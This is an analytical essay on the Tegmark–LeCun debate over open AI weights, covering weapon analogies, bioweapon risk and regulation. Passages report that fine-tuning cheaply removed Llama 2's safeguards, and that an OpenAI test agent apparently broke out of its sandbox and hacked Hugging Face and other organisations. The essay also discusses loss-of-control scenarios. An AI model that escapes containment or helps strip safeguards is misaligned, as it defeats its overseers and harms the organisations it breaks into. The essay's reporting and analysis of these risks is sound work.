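# Tegmark and LeCun on Open AI Weights: Is Releasing a Frontier Model Like Publishing a Weapon Design?

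## What Tegmark and LeCun said in 2023

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yann LeCun disagreed in public about whether companies should let anyone download the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Tegmark thought some models would be too dangerous to give away and compared releasing them to publishing the design of a weapon. LeCun rejected such comparisons, arguing that open models make AI safer and that the danger was a handful of companies controlling the technology. The dispute began in the spring and peaked in a burst of posts on X, formerly Twitter, during the week of the first international AI safety summit.

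Tegmark is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with technologies that could bring great benefits or end human civilisation. In 2023, LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and journalists often call the three men the godfathers of AI. By 2023 they disagreed about the dangers of AI. Hinton had left Google so that he could talk freely about the risk of extinction, and Bengio was arguing on Tegmark's side.

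LeCun's employer, Meta, had a stake in the question because it was giving away its Llama language models while OpenAI and Google kept their best models private. That doesn't mean he was just repeating the company's position. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* points out that he could have worked almost anywhere and suggests that he may have started Meta's open strategy himself.

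### Model weights and open release

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, its weights. Training starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them so the model gets better at predicting the next piece of a text. By the end, the weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. The software that runs them is short by comparison and easy to get, so anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

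A company can sell the use of a model without handing over the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, its strongest model of 2023. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website fast.ai, describes the public as having a "tightly controlled and tuned" chat interface to GPT-4 but not full access to the model. The model runs on the company's servers and users receive only its answers, so the company can filter requests, keep records, ban accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off.

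Users of an open-weight model can download the weights and run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they use the model. They can also fine-tune it (train it further on new examples), and a modest amount of fine-tuning can stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall copies once they spread. The same features attract honest users. A hospital can keep its records on site, and a small firm can adapt a model without depending on a supplier. A leaked Google memo from 2023, which the news site DailyAI quotes, described open models as "faster, more customizable, more private" than the company's own.

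Tegmark and LeCun usually said "open source" when they meant open weights. Strictly, open source also requires openness about code and training data, and Meta did not publish the data behind Llama 2. The looser usage matters little in this dispute, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

### From the pause letter to the Senate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no pause followed. Tegmark later told The Guardian (2023) that many company leaders had privately wanted one but felt trapped in a "race to the bottom". The letter concerned the development of new models, so a company could have complied with it and still released the weights of every model it already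 had.

On 2 April LeCun wrote on X that people were "hyperventilating" about AI risk only because they believed the myth of the hard take-off, the idea that humanity is doomed the minute somebody turns on a superintelligent system (one that far exceeds people at almost every mental task). Later that month Tegmark discussed release and made his comparison with weapons on the researcher Lex Fridman's podcast.

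Tegmark and LeCun debated at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June, in a Munk Debate on the resolution that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Tegmark and Bengio in favour, with LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute against. In the opening vote, 67% of the audience backed the resolution. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a closing three-point swing against it, which made LeCun and Mitchell the winners under the organiser's rules, though a clear majority still agreed with Tegmark. The resolution did not mention open models, so the vote did not measure the audience's views on releasing weights.

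In July Meta released Llama 2 for download. LeCun wrote some months later that the "groundswell of interest" in the first Llama had persuaded Meta's leadership that the benefits of an open release would far outweigh the risks. He defended open models before the US Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September.

Two days after that hearing, The Guardian published its interview with Tegmark, in which he urged governments to act on AI models that the public can obtain and adapt. "Dangerous technology should not be open source," he said, applying the rule to both bio-weapons and software. This is his plainest statement of the comparison in print, though he did not specify in that sentence which models are dangerous enough to count.

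### The exchange of 29 October

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On 29 October, three days before it opened, Tegmark told LeCun on X that he would love to hear him "make arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, for seeing that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". He credited that case to Alan Turing, Hinton, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

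LeCun replied that the three executives were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and that they were attempting regulatory capture, meaning that they wanted to shape the rules of their industry to suit themselves. He also criticized Tegmark and his allies, saying that "You, Geoff, and Yoshua" were "giving ammunition to those who are lobbying for a ban" on open AI research and development.

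LeCun's reply was long, and news outlets carried different parts of it. Waite (2023), in *Can the world's first AI safety summit help avert the apocalypse?*, quotes his warning that if "your fear-mongering campaigns succeed", a small number of companies will control AI, which he says he and his reader would both call a catastrophe. Waite takes "your" to mean Altman and Hassabis, but LeCun was writing to Tegmark. The Decoder's list of the supposed lobbyists has Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in place of Amodei, but the post as DailyAI reproduces it names Amodei.

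LeCun answered the demand for arguments by saying that he had already made plenty of them and that the doomsday scenarios were "preposterous". Most of his post argued for openness. Tangermann, in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*, quotes its central argument that AI systems will become the store of all human knowledge and culture, so the platforms must be free and open for everyone to contribute to. LeCun expected that if regulation eliminated open source AI, a few companies from China and the American West Coast would "control people's entire digital diet". He said this prospect kept him up at night.

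The two posts overlap little. Tegmark wrote about whether AI might wipe people out, and he mentioned neither open models nor weapons. LeCun brought up open models because he believed others would use fear of extinction to get such models banned.

Tegmark seems to have noticed the change of subject. In an archive of LeCun's posts on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, LeCun writes that Tegmark was asking "(again) why I think AI won't kill us all" and claimed that existential risk "is disconnected from the question of open source AI". The archive is undated but appears to run from newest to oldest, which would put this post shortly before one that DailyAI dates to 31 October, so LeCun probably wrote it between 29 and 31 October. The archive doesn't include Tegmark's own words, and LeCun's paraphrase deserves some caution because he was arguing with Tegmark at the time.

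If the paraphrase is fair, Tegmark's claim was mostly consistent with what he had said in June. In an interview before the Munk Debate, he told its host, Rudyard Griffiths, that AI could finish humanity off in three ways. An AI could pursue goals that clash with ours, a malicious person could order an obedient AI to kill, or people could gradually lose control as machines outcompeted them at every job, including running companies and armies. A model locked in a company's data centre could cause the first or third just as well as a downloaded one. But the danger from a malicious user depends heavily on who can get hold of the model and whether anyone can refuse the order. So "disconnected" is too strong, at least for that scenario, on which the comparison with weapons mainly depends.

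### Skynet and "Let's open source nuclear weapons too"

There was also a second argument, which people easily confuse with the first. At about the time of his exchange with Tegmark, LeCun said that many AI doom scenarios sounded like science fiction. He asked whether Skynet, the military AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, could have taken over if it had been open source.

Hinton answered on 31 October. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," he wrote, adding that "the good guys (us) will always have bigger ones" than the bad guys, so all should be well. The second part mocked an argument LeCun had made in his June interview with Griffiths, that if bad actors got powerful AI, the good people would have more powerful AI because they were far more numerous and better funded.

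Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* quotes LeCun's response: "AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities." He did not see how the analogy was relevant.

Hinton and LeCun also argued about motives that day. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, had told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Hinton cited himself as evidence against this, since he had left Google to speak about the threat. LeCun accepted that Hinton was sincere, but wrote that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to protect their business by banning open research, open source code and open models. Hinton's resignation does not rebut that charge, because an honest person can still be useful to a lobbyist. The charge also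 does not show that Hinton was wrong about the danger.

On 1 November, as the summit opened, LeCun said that regulating products was fine, and necessary for something like driving assistance. He opposed regulating research and development, especially through "arbitrary limits on computation levels". He and some 70 others also signed an open letter, organised by the Mozilla Foundation, in favour of "openness, transparency, and broad access" in AI.

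At the summit, Tegmark said the debate between people who worry about extinction and people who worry about AI's immediate harms was "starting to melt away." He thought the two groups had begun to see each other as allies. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, an article about open and closed models, quotes the remark from a Bloomberg report, but Tegmark was not talking about his disagreement with LeCun.

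### Who compared AI with weapons

Tegmark made the comparison on the podcast in April and to The Guardian in September. He may also have made it on X, but no such post has turned up. The famous line about open-sourcing nuclear weapons is from Hinton, who said it in reply to the question about Skynet.

The Guardian's September article also quotes an unnamed British expert who likened the release of Llama 2 to "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Waite, writing during the summit, treats the nuclear comparison as a common retort to LeCun but doesn't attribute it to anyone in particular. Tegmark's opening statement in Toronto is a less certain example. According to a machine-made summary, Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, he traced the growing "blast radius" of technology from rocks through bombs to nuclear and biological weapons, with superhuman AI still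 to come. If that is accurate, he was comparing how much damage each could do, which is a separate question from whether anyone should publish the design.

LeCun had been rejecting the analogy for weeks before Hinton's joke. When someone asked whether America would have disclosed the details of the Manhattan Project, he answered, "Repeat after me: AI is not a weapon." When another person complained of being tired of hearing AI models likened to nuclear weapons, LeCun said he was too, because nuclear weapons destroy complexity and AI increases it. Both posts appear to date from mid-October, because in the archive they sit among his reactions to the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October. By his account, LeCun also made a nuclear comparison of his own during the Munk Debate, when he asked Tegmark why he wasn't worried that some students in his nuclear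 physics class "could be baby Hitlers".

LeCun's best-known reply answered Hinton's version of the argument, which referred to nuclear weapons. LeCun could fairly say that people build those to destroy cities and build AI for something else. That reply does little to answer Tegmark's rule in The Guardian, which covers any sufficiently dangerous technology, including software that its makers meant to be useful.

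## Tegmark's case: some technologies should not be published

On Lex Fridman's podcast in April 2023, about a month after OpenAI launched GPT-4, Tegmark explained why he would keep some models private. He did not oppose open source in general. According to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a machine-made summary of the episode, he called MIT the cradle of the open source movement but said there would always be some things that people keep back. He included GPT-4 because he thought it was powerful enough to be an information hazard, meaning knowledge that does harm by spreading. In another machine-made summary, Summify's *Max Tegmark*, he compares releasing GPT-4 to releasing instructions for building weapons or toxins. Neither summary preserves his exact words, but the gist matches the rule he gave The Guardian that September.

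According to Video Highlight's account, the harms Tegmark expected from GPT-4 itself were misinformation, offensive cyber weapons and, worst of all, the chance that a language model would become a "bootloader" for something stronger. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Tegmark feared that people would use models like GPT-4 to start a more powerful AI that was connected to the internet and could manipulate people. The account doesn't list toxins among the harms he expected from GPT-4.

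### Was GPT-4 the right place to draw the line?

Tegmark opposed open-sourcing a product already on sale, but even OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever objected only to open-sourcing future models. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), a short clip from the same month, Sutskever said that current models were not that capable yet, but that it would be irresponsible to open-source the powerful models to come. He granted that open release keeps power from concentrating among the people who build AI. His employer had a commercial reason to favor keeping powerful models closed.

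Sutskever's timing has held up better. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version roughly matched GPT-4, and developers in several countries have since published much more capable models. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, counts five advanced general-purpose models less than a year old among the ten most downloaded text generators of July 2025. Anyone with suitable hardware can now run a better model than the one Tegmark wanted to keep private, and nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to such a model.

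A measure that Tegmark later helped develop also makes GPT-4 look like an early place to stop. In *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, a July 2026 Democracy Now! interview, he mentioned a paper he had co-written that measures how close AI has come to doing everything as well as a well-educated person. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. But the score measures breadth, and a narrow system can also be dangerous.

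He did have a case for caution in April 2023. The public had only had GPT-4 for a few weeks, and nobody knew what people would get it to do. A company can't undo the release of a model, but if it waits too long it can still publish the model the next year. That is a good reason to wait and test, but it gets weaker as the test results come in. One badly placed line doesn't prove that there should be no line, but it does show how easily a worried expert can draw it too low. That matters a good deal if governments are going to enforce it.

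### The argument in steps

Tegmark made his case in conversation and left several steps unspoken. Written out, with GPT-4 set aside, it goes roughly like this:

1. A capable enough model would give many people the ability to do catastrophic harm, which they now lack.
2. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.
3. Safeguards do not bind a person who holds the weights.
4. A few malicious users would be enough for a catastrophe.
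5. So, beyond some level of capability, developers should not release the weights.

Evidence for the third premise is easily mistaken for evidence for the first, because a model may be willing to help and still be no use. In *Public Weights?*, Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity and blogs as jefftk (2023), discussed an experiment in which his colleagues at SecureBio cheaply stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2. The model would then answer questions about how to obtain the 1918 flu virus. Kaufman liked the work but thought the paper shifted between two claims: that people can easily remove the safeguards from public weights, and that a model without safeguards is already a real help to someone planning a pandemic.

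The first and fourth premises work together, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each person able to start a pandemic has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. If a thousand people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 0.1%. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63%. The calculation assumes that people act independently, which isn't quite true, but it explains why the decency of most users does so little to reassure Tegmark's side.

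Defenders might keep up, since they can use the same models. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source but expects attack to outpace defence in the long run. It argues that even if engineers protect infrastructure, human bodies will stay about as vulnerable as they are now.

The argument also depends on a premise missing from the list, which is that keeping the weights private keeps the dangerous ability scarce, with benefits that outweigh the drawbacks. If a rival lab publishes an equally good model a month later, the first lab's restraint has only delayed access by a month. Tegmark recognises at least some of the drawbacks. On the podcast he warned that AI weapons could let a very few people dominate everyone else, which is similar to LeCun's fear of a handful of companies in control.

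The second and third premises apply easily to weapon designs, because nobody can withdraw a published bomb design and it has no safeguards to remove. The first premise fits nuclear weapons poorly. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are so hard to make and so closely guarded that someone with a good design still has most of the work ahead. Pathogens are a closer match, because they need no rare metal and a contagious one spreads by itself, so a very small group could do enormous damage. Biology is therefore a better source of comparisons than Hinton's remark about nuclear weapons. But unlike any weapon design, a language model also has ordinary uses, such as writing software and explaining medical results, so society would lose far more by suppressing one than the almost nothing it loses by suppressing plans for a bomb.

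### The virus genome

In an essay answering people who dismiss the dangers of AI, Bengio used a biological comparison, asking whether it would be best to share the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He wrote that readers who found the answer obvious should "think twice about the case for AGI algorithms and parameters". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can, and its parameters are its weights.

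But scientists do share such sequences. In *Yoshua Bengio*, a thread about the essay on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that the US National Institutes of Health publishes the genome of variola major, the virus that causes smallpox, and thought this was beneficial because of the research it allows. On this view, anyone who uses Bengio's argument must show either that the institutes are wrong to publish the genome or that releasing AI weights is more dangerous than doing so.

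Another commenter accepted the first option and called the publication of so much virology a dangerous mistake, while admitting that few scientists agree. That position is consistent, but it makes Bengio's question much less persuasive, because he was relying on readers to find the answer obvious and the people who run the genome databases evidently think the opposite is obvious.

The second option offers a better reply. A published genome is a string of letters, and publishing it was tolerable because few people have the skill to turn it into a live virus, grow it and spread it. A capable model might supply that skill by answering questions at every stage and working out why an experiment failed, for any number of people at once. It could also do this for every sequence ever published, so releasing the model might make decades of harmless publications dangerous.

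Companies already take this possibility seriously. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* cites Anthropic's statement that it could not rule out that one of its models would significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons. Anthropic was mainly worried about biological weapons. Its statement falls well short of showing that the model would give this help, but the worry is precisely that a model might supply the skill that a genome doesn't provide.

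A comment in the LessWrong thread points to a weakness in the reply. The commenter quotes the virologist Vincent Racaniello of Columbia University, who said that any "third-rate terrorist" could synthesise DNA from a published sequence. Making the DNA is only part of the job, but if the rest were equally easy, scarce skill could not be what has protected people so far. More likely, hardly anyone would want to start a plague, and a model that teaches the skill would then add little risk. Bengio's comparison therefore works only if the skill is scarce and a model can teach it, which experiments would need to test.

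### When the model itself is the danger

In the cases so far, a person wants to kill and the model helps. Tegmark gives more weight to the danger that people lose control of the AI. The chapter list for his Lex Fridman Podcast episode is a rough guide to the proportions. In a conversation of more than two and a half hours, the chapter on open source ran for six and a half minutes, the one on maintaining control for nearly 29, and one on how AI might kill everybody for another ten. In *Summary*, a set of notes on the episode, the listener Madhav reports that Tegmark worried much more about an AI that hurt people by accident or while pursuing some other goal than about one that meant to hurt them.

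A blueprint is a poor analogy for the danger of an AI with goals of its own. Such an AI threatens even the people who keep it locked up, while a blueprint is harmless until somebody builds from it. When Tegmark talks about control, he tends to use other analogies. On the podcast he compared AI development to a nuclear reactor, which needs something to hold the reaction in check. In 2026 he likened AI that improves itself to "digital gain of function research", after experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The obvious fear about those experiments is that a virus will escape from the laboratory, which can happen even if nobody publishes the results.

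His advice on the podcast also went well beyond publication. By Video Highlight's account, he thought companies should not train language models on code, teach them how to manipulate humans or offer them through an API, which lets other people's programs use a model. He saw GPT-4 as an oracle, a system that only answers questions. But once outsiders could call it from their own software, they could build agents around it that act in the world, even without access to the weights.

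By July 2026 Tegmark could cite a real case, an experimental agent that OpenAI said had gone rogue during an internal test. He told Democracy Now! that the agent worked at its task for four and a half days, then hacked its way onto the open internet and into four other organisations. One was Hugging Face, where it took over several computer clusters and stole data. Tegmark said the incident had done no enormous harm and called it a "canary in the coal mine". OpenAI was running the agent itself, so a rule against publishing weights would not have prevented the break-ins.

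Open release could still make such accidents more likely, because many more people would be running the system. *Should AI Be Open?* (Alexander, 2015), an essay on the website of Tegmark's institute, imagines a version of the blueprint story that fits this risk. Thinkers in the 1920s dread one nation alone having the atomic bomb. Their physicists discover a bomb that anybody can build out of car parts, but a small mistake in building it blows up half the world. To prevent a monopoly, the thinkers send the instructions to every household, where a clumsy builder could cause the disaster without any malice.

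The fourth premise, rewritten this way, would be that one careless user is enough. But the conclusion would then be too weak, because if nobody knows how to control a system, its developer shouldn't be running it either, and whether to publish it is secondary.

### From publishing to building

Tegmark's later campaigns have mostly been about what companies may build. The 2023 open letter asked for a six-month pause. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. In *Superintelligence*, a debate on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Tegmark made the case for a ban to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy. If such a ban worked, nobody could publish a superintelligence because none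 would exist.

Tegmark's conversation with Fridman gives an idea of what he might accept as evidence of control. He suggested that computers should refuse to run an AI unless it comes with a mathematical proof that it is trustworthy, whereas antivirus software runs anything it doesn't recognise as harmful. Proofs are much easier to check than to find, and a short program can check one that is far too long for a person to read. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher more pessimistic than Tegmark, had argued that a superintelligence could lie in its proof. Tegmark answered that it couldn't fool the checker, because the checker is just a piece of code.

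That answer covers errors in the proof, but people would still have to define "trustworthy" precisely, and they may get it wrong. The scheme is also hard to apply to open weights, because anyone who downloads a proven model can retrain it, after which the proof no longer applies, and run it on a machine without a checker.

In the 2026 interview, Tegmark said that a health inspector can stop him from selling sandwiches if there are rats in his kitchen, but could not stop him from releasing "an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists" or superintelligent robots that he doesn't know how to control. He wants AI companies to meet safety standards before they release a product, as drug companies must. He also wants a red line against recursive self-improvement, in which an AI creates its own successor without human help. This resembles the bootloader worry of 2023, except that the AI itself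 now builds the successor.

He did not mention open weights in that interview, and no statement of his about them from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. His proposed standards would still apply to them. His example of an untested product was thalidomide, which caused babies to be born without arms and legs. Drug companies could take thalidomide off the market, but a developer cannot take back weights after releasing them. An inspector would therefore have to judge an open model by the worst that its users could turn it into, but could judge a closed model by what the company lets users do with it. This would make the same standard much harder for open models to meet, even if nobody wrote it with them in mind.

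## LeCun's case: AI is not a weapon and openness makes it safer

LeCun raised three objections to comparing AI with weapons. He also argued that open models would make people safer, which could be true even if the comparison were sound. He gave his reasons in posts, interviews and a Senate hearing, and some are much stronger than others.

### What AI is for

In February 2024 LeCun sat on a panel at the World AI Cannes Festival with Mark Brakel, policy director of Tegmark's Future of Life Institute. Wodecki (2024) reports in *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* that LeCun called the nuclear analogy "ridiculous" for the reason he had given Hinton: AI makes people smarter, whereas people design nuclear weapons to wipe out cities. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, argued more carefully that a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, while AI has many applications. If she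 is right, the nuclear counterpart of AI is something like nuclear physics, which universities teach openly.

But people who download a model can use it for purposes its developer never intended. Tegmark's comparison is about what a release lets strangers do, and many useful technologies are dangerous in that sense. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so governments restrict their export even to buyers who want only electricity. Brakel told the panel that humanity had already decided to handle some technologies with care, such as human cloning and open source nuclear research.

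Before the Munk Debate, LeCun told Griffiths that people in the 1950s had seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets, then dropped them because it was "too dangerous to have nuclear energy going around everywhere". He mentioned both radiation and proliferation. Nuclear cars were not meant as weapons, so LeCun evidently accepts that a useful invention can be too dangerous to hand out, though he doesn't think AI is one.

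A model's purpose does affect how much danger would justify keeping its weights private. At Cannes, LeCun proposed judging AI by whether humanity would be better off with it or without it, a sensible test for a technology with millions of honest users. But the decision about weights is narrower, because a company that keeps them private can still sell access to the model. The public then loses only the additional benefits of openness, such as privacy and the freedom to adapt the model.

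### Knowledge and laboratory work

LeCun's second objection was that information alone doesn't make anyone dangerous. In his archived posts on Hugging Face, he accepted that a language model might save a would-be attacker a little time over a web search, but asked whether that person could then do "the hard lab work". In January 2024 he told TIME that a RAND Corporation study had found that current systems didn't make it easier to come up with recipes for bioweapons. He said this was because they mostly repeat their public training data, "which means you can get it from Google".

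LeCun made the same point at the Munk Debate when he asked about the possible "baby Hitlers" in Tegmark's nuclear physics class. Tegmark teaches his students without much fear because someone who understands a chain reaction is still a long way from having a bomb. LeCun's question implies that the same knowledge in a chatbot shouldn't be feared either. He also commented "Good question" when he shared a post asking why universities may teach virology but language models must not explain it.

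A class differs from a capable model because a degree takes years, which puts off most people with a sudden urge to kill, and the teachers get to know their students. A good enough model might also help someone fix failed experiments, whereas a lecturer doesn't stay on hand to do that for former students.

Whether LeCun is right depends on how much practical help a model gives, and the answer can change with the next model. He partly accepted this. "Now, future systems are a different story," he told TIME, right after citing the RAND study. He also welcomed the British government's plan to test models, because he thought the field was "rife with wild speculations" and badly needed data.

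### Are language models a dead end?

LeCun's third objection was that the machine Tegmark feared did not exist and that nobody would build it by enlarging language models. He told TIME that such models were "not a path towards human-level intelligence", and he supported this by comparing the text they learned from with what a child sees. A large model learned from about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old had been awake for about 16,000 hours and had taken in some 20 megabytes a second through the eyes, for a total of roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much.

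The interviewer, Billy Perrigo, objected that the text contains humanity's recorded knowledge, while the child mostly learns how objects behave. LeCun replied that most human knowledge never gets into text. He may be right, but counting bytes doesn't show it, because much of what the eye takes in is repetitive. A system could also lack a toddler's common sense and still contain enough knowledge of virology to be dangerous. Perrigo wrote afterwards that AIs "don't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous".

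Apart from GPT-4, Tegmark was mainly worried about models that nobody had built yet, so pointing out that they don't exist does little to address his concern. LeCun's policy didn't depend on that point either. When Perrigo asked whether Meta should keep releasing its models as they approached human-level intelligence, LeCun said, "The first-order answer is yes."

In his interview with Griffiths, LeCun said that if simply enlarging systems like ChatGPT produced human-level intelligence, those systems would be "intrinsically unsafe". He wasn't worried, because he didn't expect this to work and thought he had a safer design, though he hadn't built it. He bet that models like ChatGPT would disappear within five years, by June 2028, but in June 2026 he was still describing them as the basis of a platform that many people rely on. If enlarging them does produce human-level intelligence, his own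 view of their safety gives Tegmark's side a strong argument.

### Outside scrutiny

LeCun made his fullest public case for openness to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI and said that openly sharing current technology would help with both. He pointed to the software that runs the internet, such as the operating system Linux and the web server Apache, whose code anyone can read. He argued that if outsiders could test AI models too, they would find vulnerabilities that an open community could deal with in public.

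The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, was wary of talk of "democratizing access". In the official record, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he says it reminded him of social media companies in the late 1990s, which promised to work out the guardrails later. LeCun replied that the models released so far were basic infrastructure and not much use until somebody customised them. He said open internet software had beaten its commercial rivals because it was more secure and easier to adapt. That is a reasonable explanation of why open platforms win, but it doesn't answer Warner's question about how to put guardrails on them.

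Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who testified alongside LeCun, agreed with him about internet protocols but was "less convinced" that open source was the best way to reduce harm from specific, powerful models. He preferred OpenAI's arrangement for ChatGPT, which let outsiders build on the model while the company set rules for its use.

The Linux comparison is flawed because people install security patches to protect themselves from attack, while someone planning an attack with a model has no such reason to replace it with a safer version. Outside scrutiny should help with faults that hurt the user, such as errors and bias, and researchers may learn things from open weights that improve every company's safeguards. But scrutiny does much less to prevent deliberate misuse of copies already in circulation.

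LeCun also told the senators that sharing current tools would help America develop AI faster than its adversaries. But Warner had opened the hearing by warning that published weights help foreign governments as well as start-ups. Adversaries can download them on the same day as everyone else. LeCun argued more convincingly in his posts that autumn that China was not far behind "with or without open source AI", and that no laboratory could stay both closed and at the frontier for long, because people change jobs and ideas spread. Tegmark's argument depends on private weights keeping dangerous abilities scarce, but if LeCun is right, they will not do so for long.

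LeCun said in his testimony, "That doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced." This sounds like a concession to Tegmark, though LeCun may have been talking about business rather than danger, since he immediately added that proprietary models have a role too. He didn't say which models he would hold back.

### Good AI against bad AI

LeCun expected some people to misuse AI. He told TIME that society could try to keep the technology secret and hope those people never got it, or open it as widely as possible so that progress was fast and they would "always trail behind". He favoured opening it up. "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI," he said, likening the good AIs to police or armies.

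Perrigo pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which they would lose in a world of open source AI. LeCun answered that Americans can buy a gun anywhere and that many people have "insanely powerful weapons". "And that's going well?" Perrigo asked. LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

LeCun defended open AI by comparing it with guns, which was odd because he had told people to repeat after him that AI is not a weapon. He also agreed that widely available guns are dangerous. The comparison does suggest that a society can survive having many armed people. But one gunman can kill only a limited number of people, so the comparison offers little reassurance about a pathogen that spreads by itself.

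His better examples were of software fighting software. He told Griffiths that social media companies rely heavily on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech. When someone predicted that AI would make software more secure by finding its flaws, he responded that AI could help the good guys as well as the bad ones. Defenders can copy a software fix to millions of machines. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a July 2026 statement that biology may be different (Anthropic, 2026). He worried that capable models might help people "quickly weaponize pandemic-level viruses" with easily obtained materials, whereas defending against those viruses would take years at best, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

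LeCun's argument also relies on the good side being larger and richer, which would be true even without open weights. A company could give hospitals and security teams its best model first and keep it from everyone else. Openness helps defenders only if it speeds up their work more than the attackers', and LeCun tended to assume that it would. According to CBS News' *Some experts push for transparency, open sourcing in AI development* (2023), he thought his disagreement with Hinton came down to faith in people. In Fridman's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he says that people are "fundamentally good" and that many doomers think as they do because they don't believe this. But even if most people are good, one person who isn't could start a pandemic.

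### A few companies and everyone's information

LeCun's most repeated argument is about control of information rather than weapons. He expects people to stop using search engines and put all their questions to AI assistants, which would let whoever controls the assistants control what people read. He wants many different assistants for the same reason that a democracy needs a diverse press. He told TIME that no company on the American West Coast could produce Wikipedia, because it takes contributors from everywhere, who won't work for free on a proprietary system.

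This is a serious danger, and Tegmark's rule could make it worse, though it need not if it covers only the few most capable models. A Vietnamese or Moroccan assistant can reflect local language and politics without being the world's best at virology, so countries could build one from an open model somewhat behind the frontier. LeCun would probably answer that people will "just use the best system that's around", as he said in 2026. If he is right, the safer open models might lose most of their users to a few closed ones.

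LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. The rules he mocked included an old export limit on fast computers, which by 2000 covered the PlayStation 2. His distinction between products and research works for a driving assistant, which has a maker and a buyer, but published weights don't fit it well. Someone who downloads a model to plan an attack never puts a product on the market, so a regulator who oversees only products will miss the case that worries Tegmark.

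### LeCun after Meta

By June 2026 LeCun had left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which is betting that the next revolution in AI will come from systems that can deal with the physical world. In *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) describes some of his other work since leaving, including Project Tapestry, an attempt to train a shared model across many countries. Each partner would train on its own data and send the others only the resulting parameters. LeCun said he had tried to interest Meta's leaders in the idea, but it "didn't quite fly".

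That month he gave a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). His central fear was still that a few companies would control everyone's information, but he had stopped presenting openness as a way to keep America ahead. In 2023 he told senators that the leading models should come from the United States and "share our values". At the UN he said that no AI system is unbiased and that depending on a few American and Chinese companies was dangerous for democracy and human rights. He argued that open models would give other countries sovereignty. He was addressing a different audience, and he no longer worked for an American company that was giving its models away.

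His view of language models had also shifted a little. In 2024 he said they couldn't invent new things, but in 2026 he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Hacking fits that exception well, since an attack either gets in or doesn't, but biology fits it badly because somebody has to run the experiment. So by his own reasoning, LeCun now has less reason to dismiss the danger from cyberattacks, though he told the UN that the cyber and biological dangers were both "very widely overstated".

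LeCun was no more worried after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain the agents, calling them "leaky and horribly designed". He thought such incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI labs lacked a basic understanding of cybersecurity. That may be true, but in 2023 he had told Griffiths that early systems would sit safely in a sandbox and that dangerous machines would not come about "just because we are careless". If OpenAI can't build a sound sandbox, many of the people who download an open model will probably do worse.

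### The quarrel with Amodei

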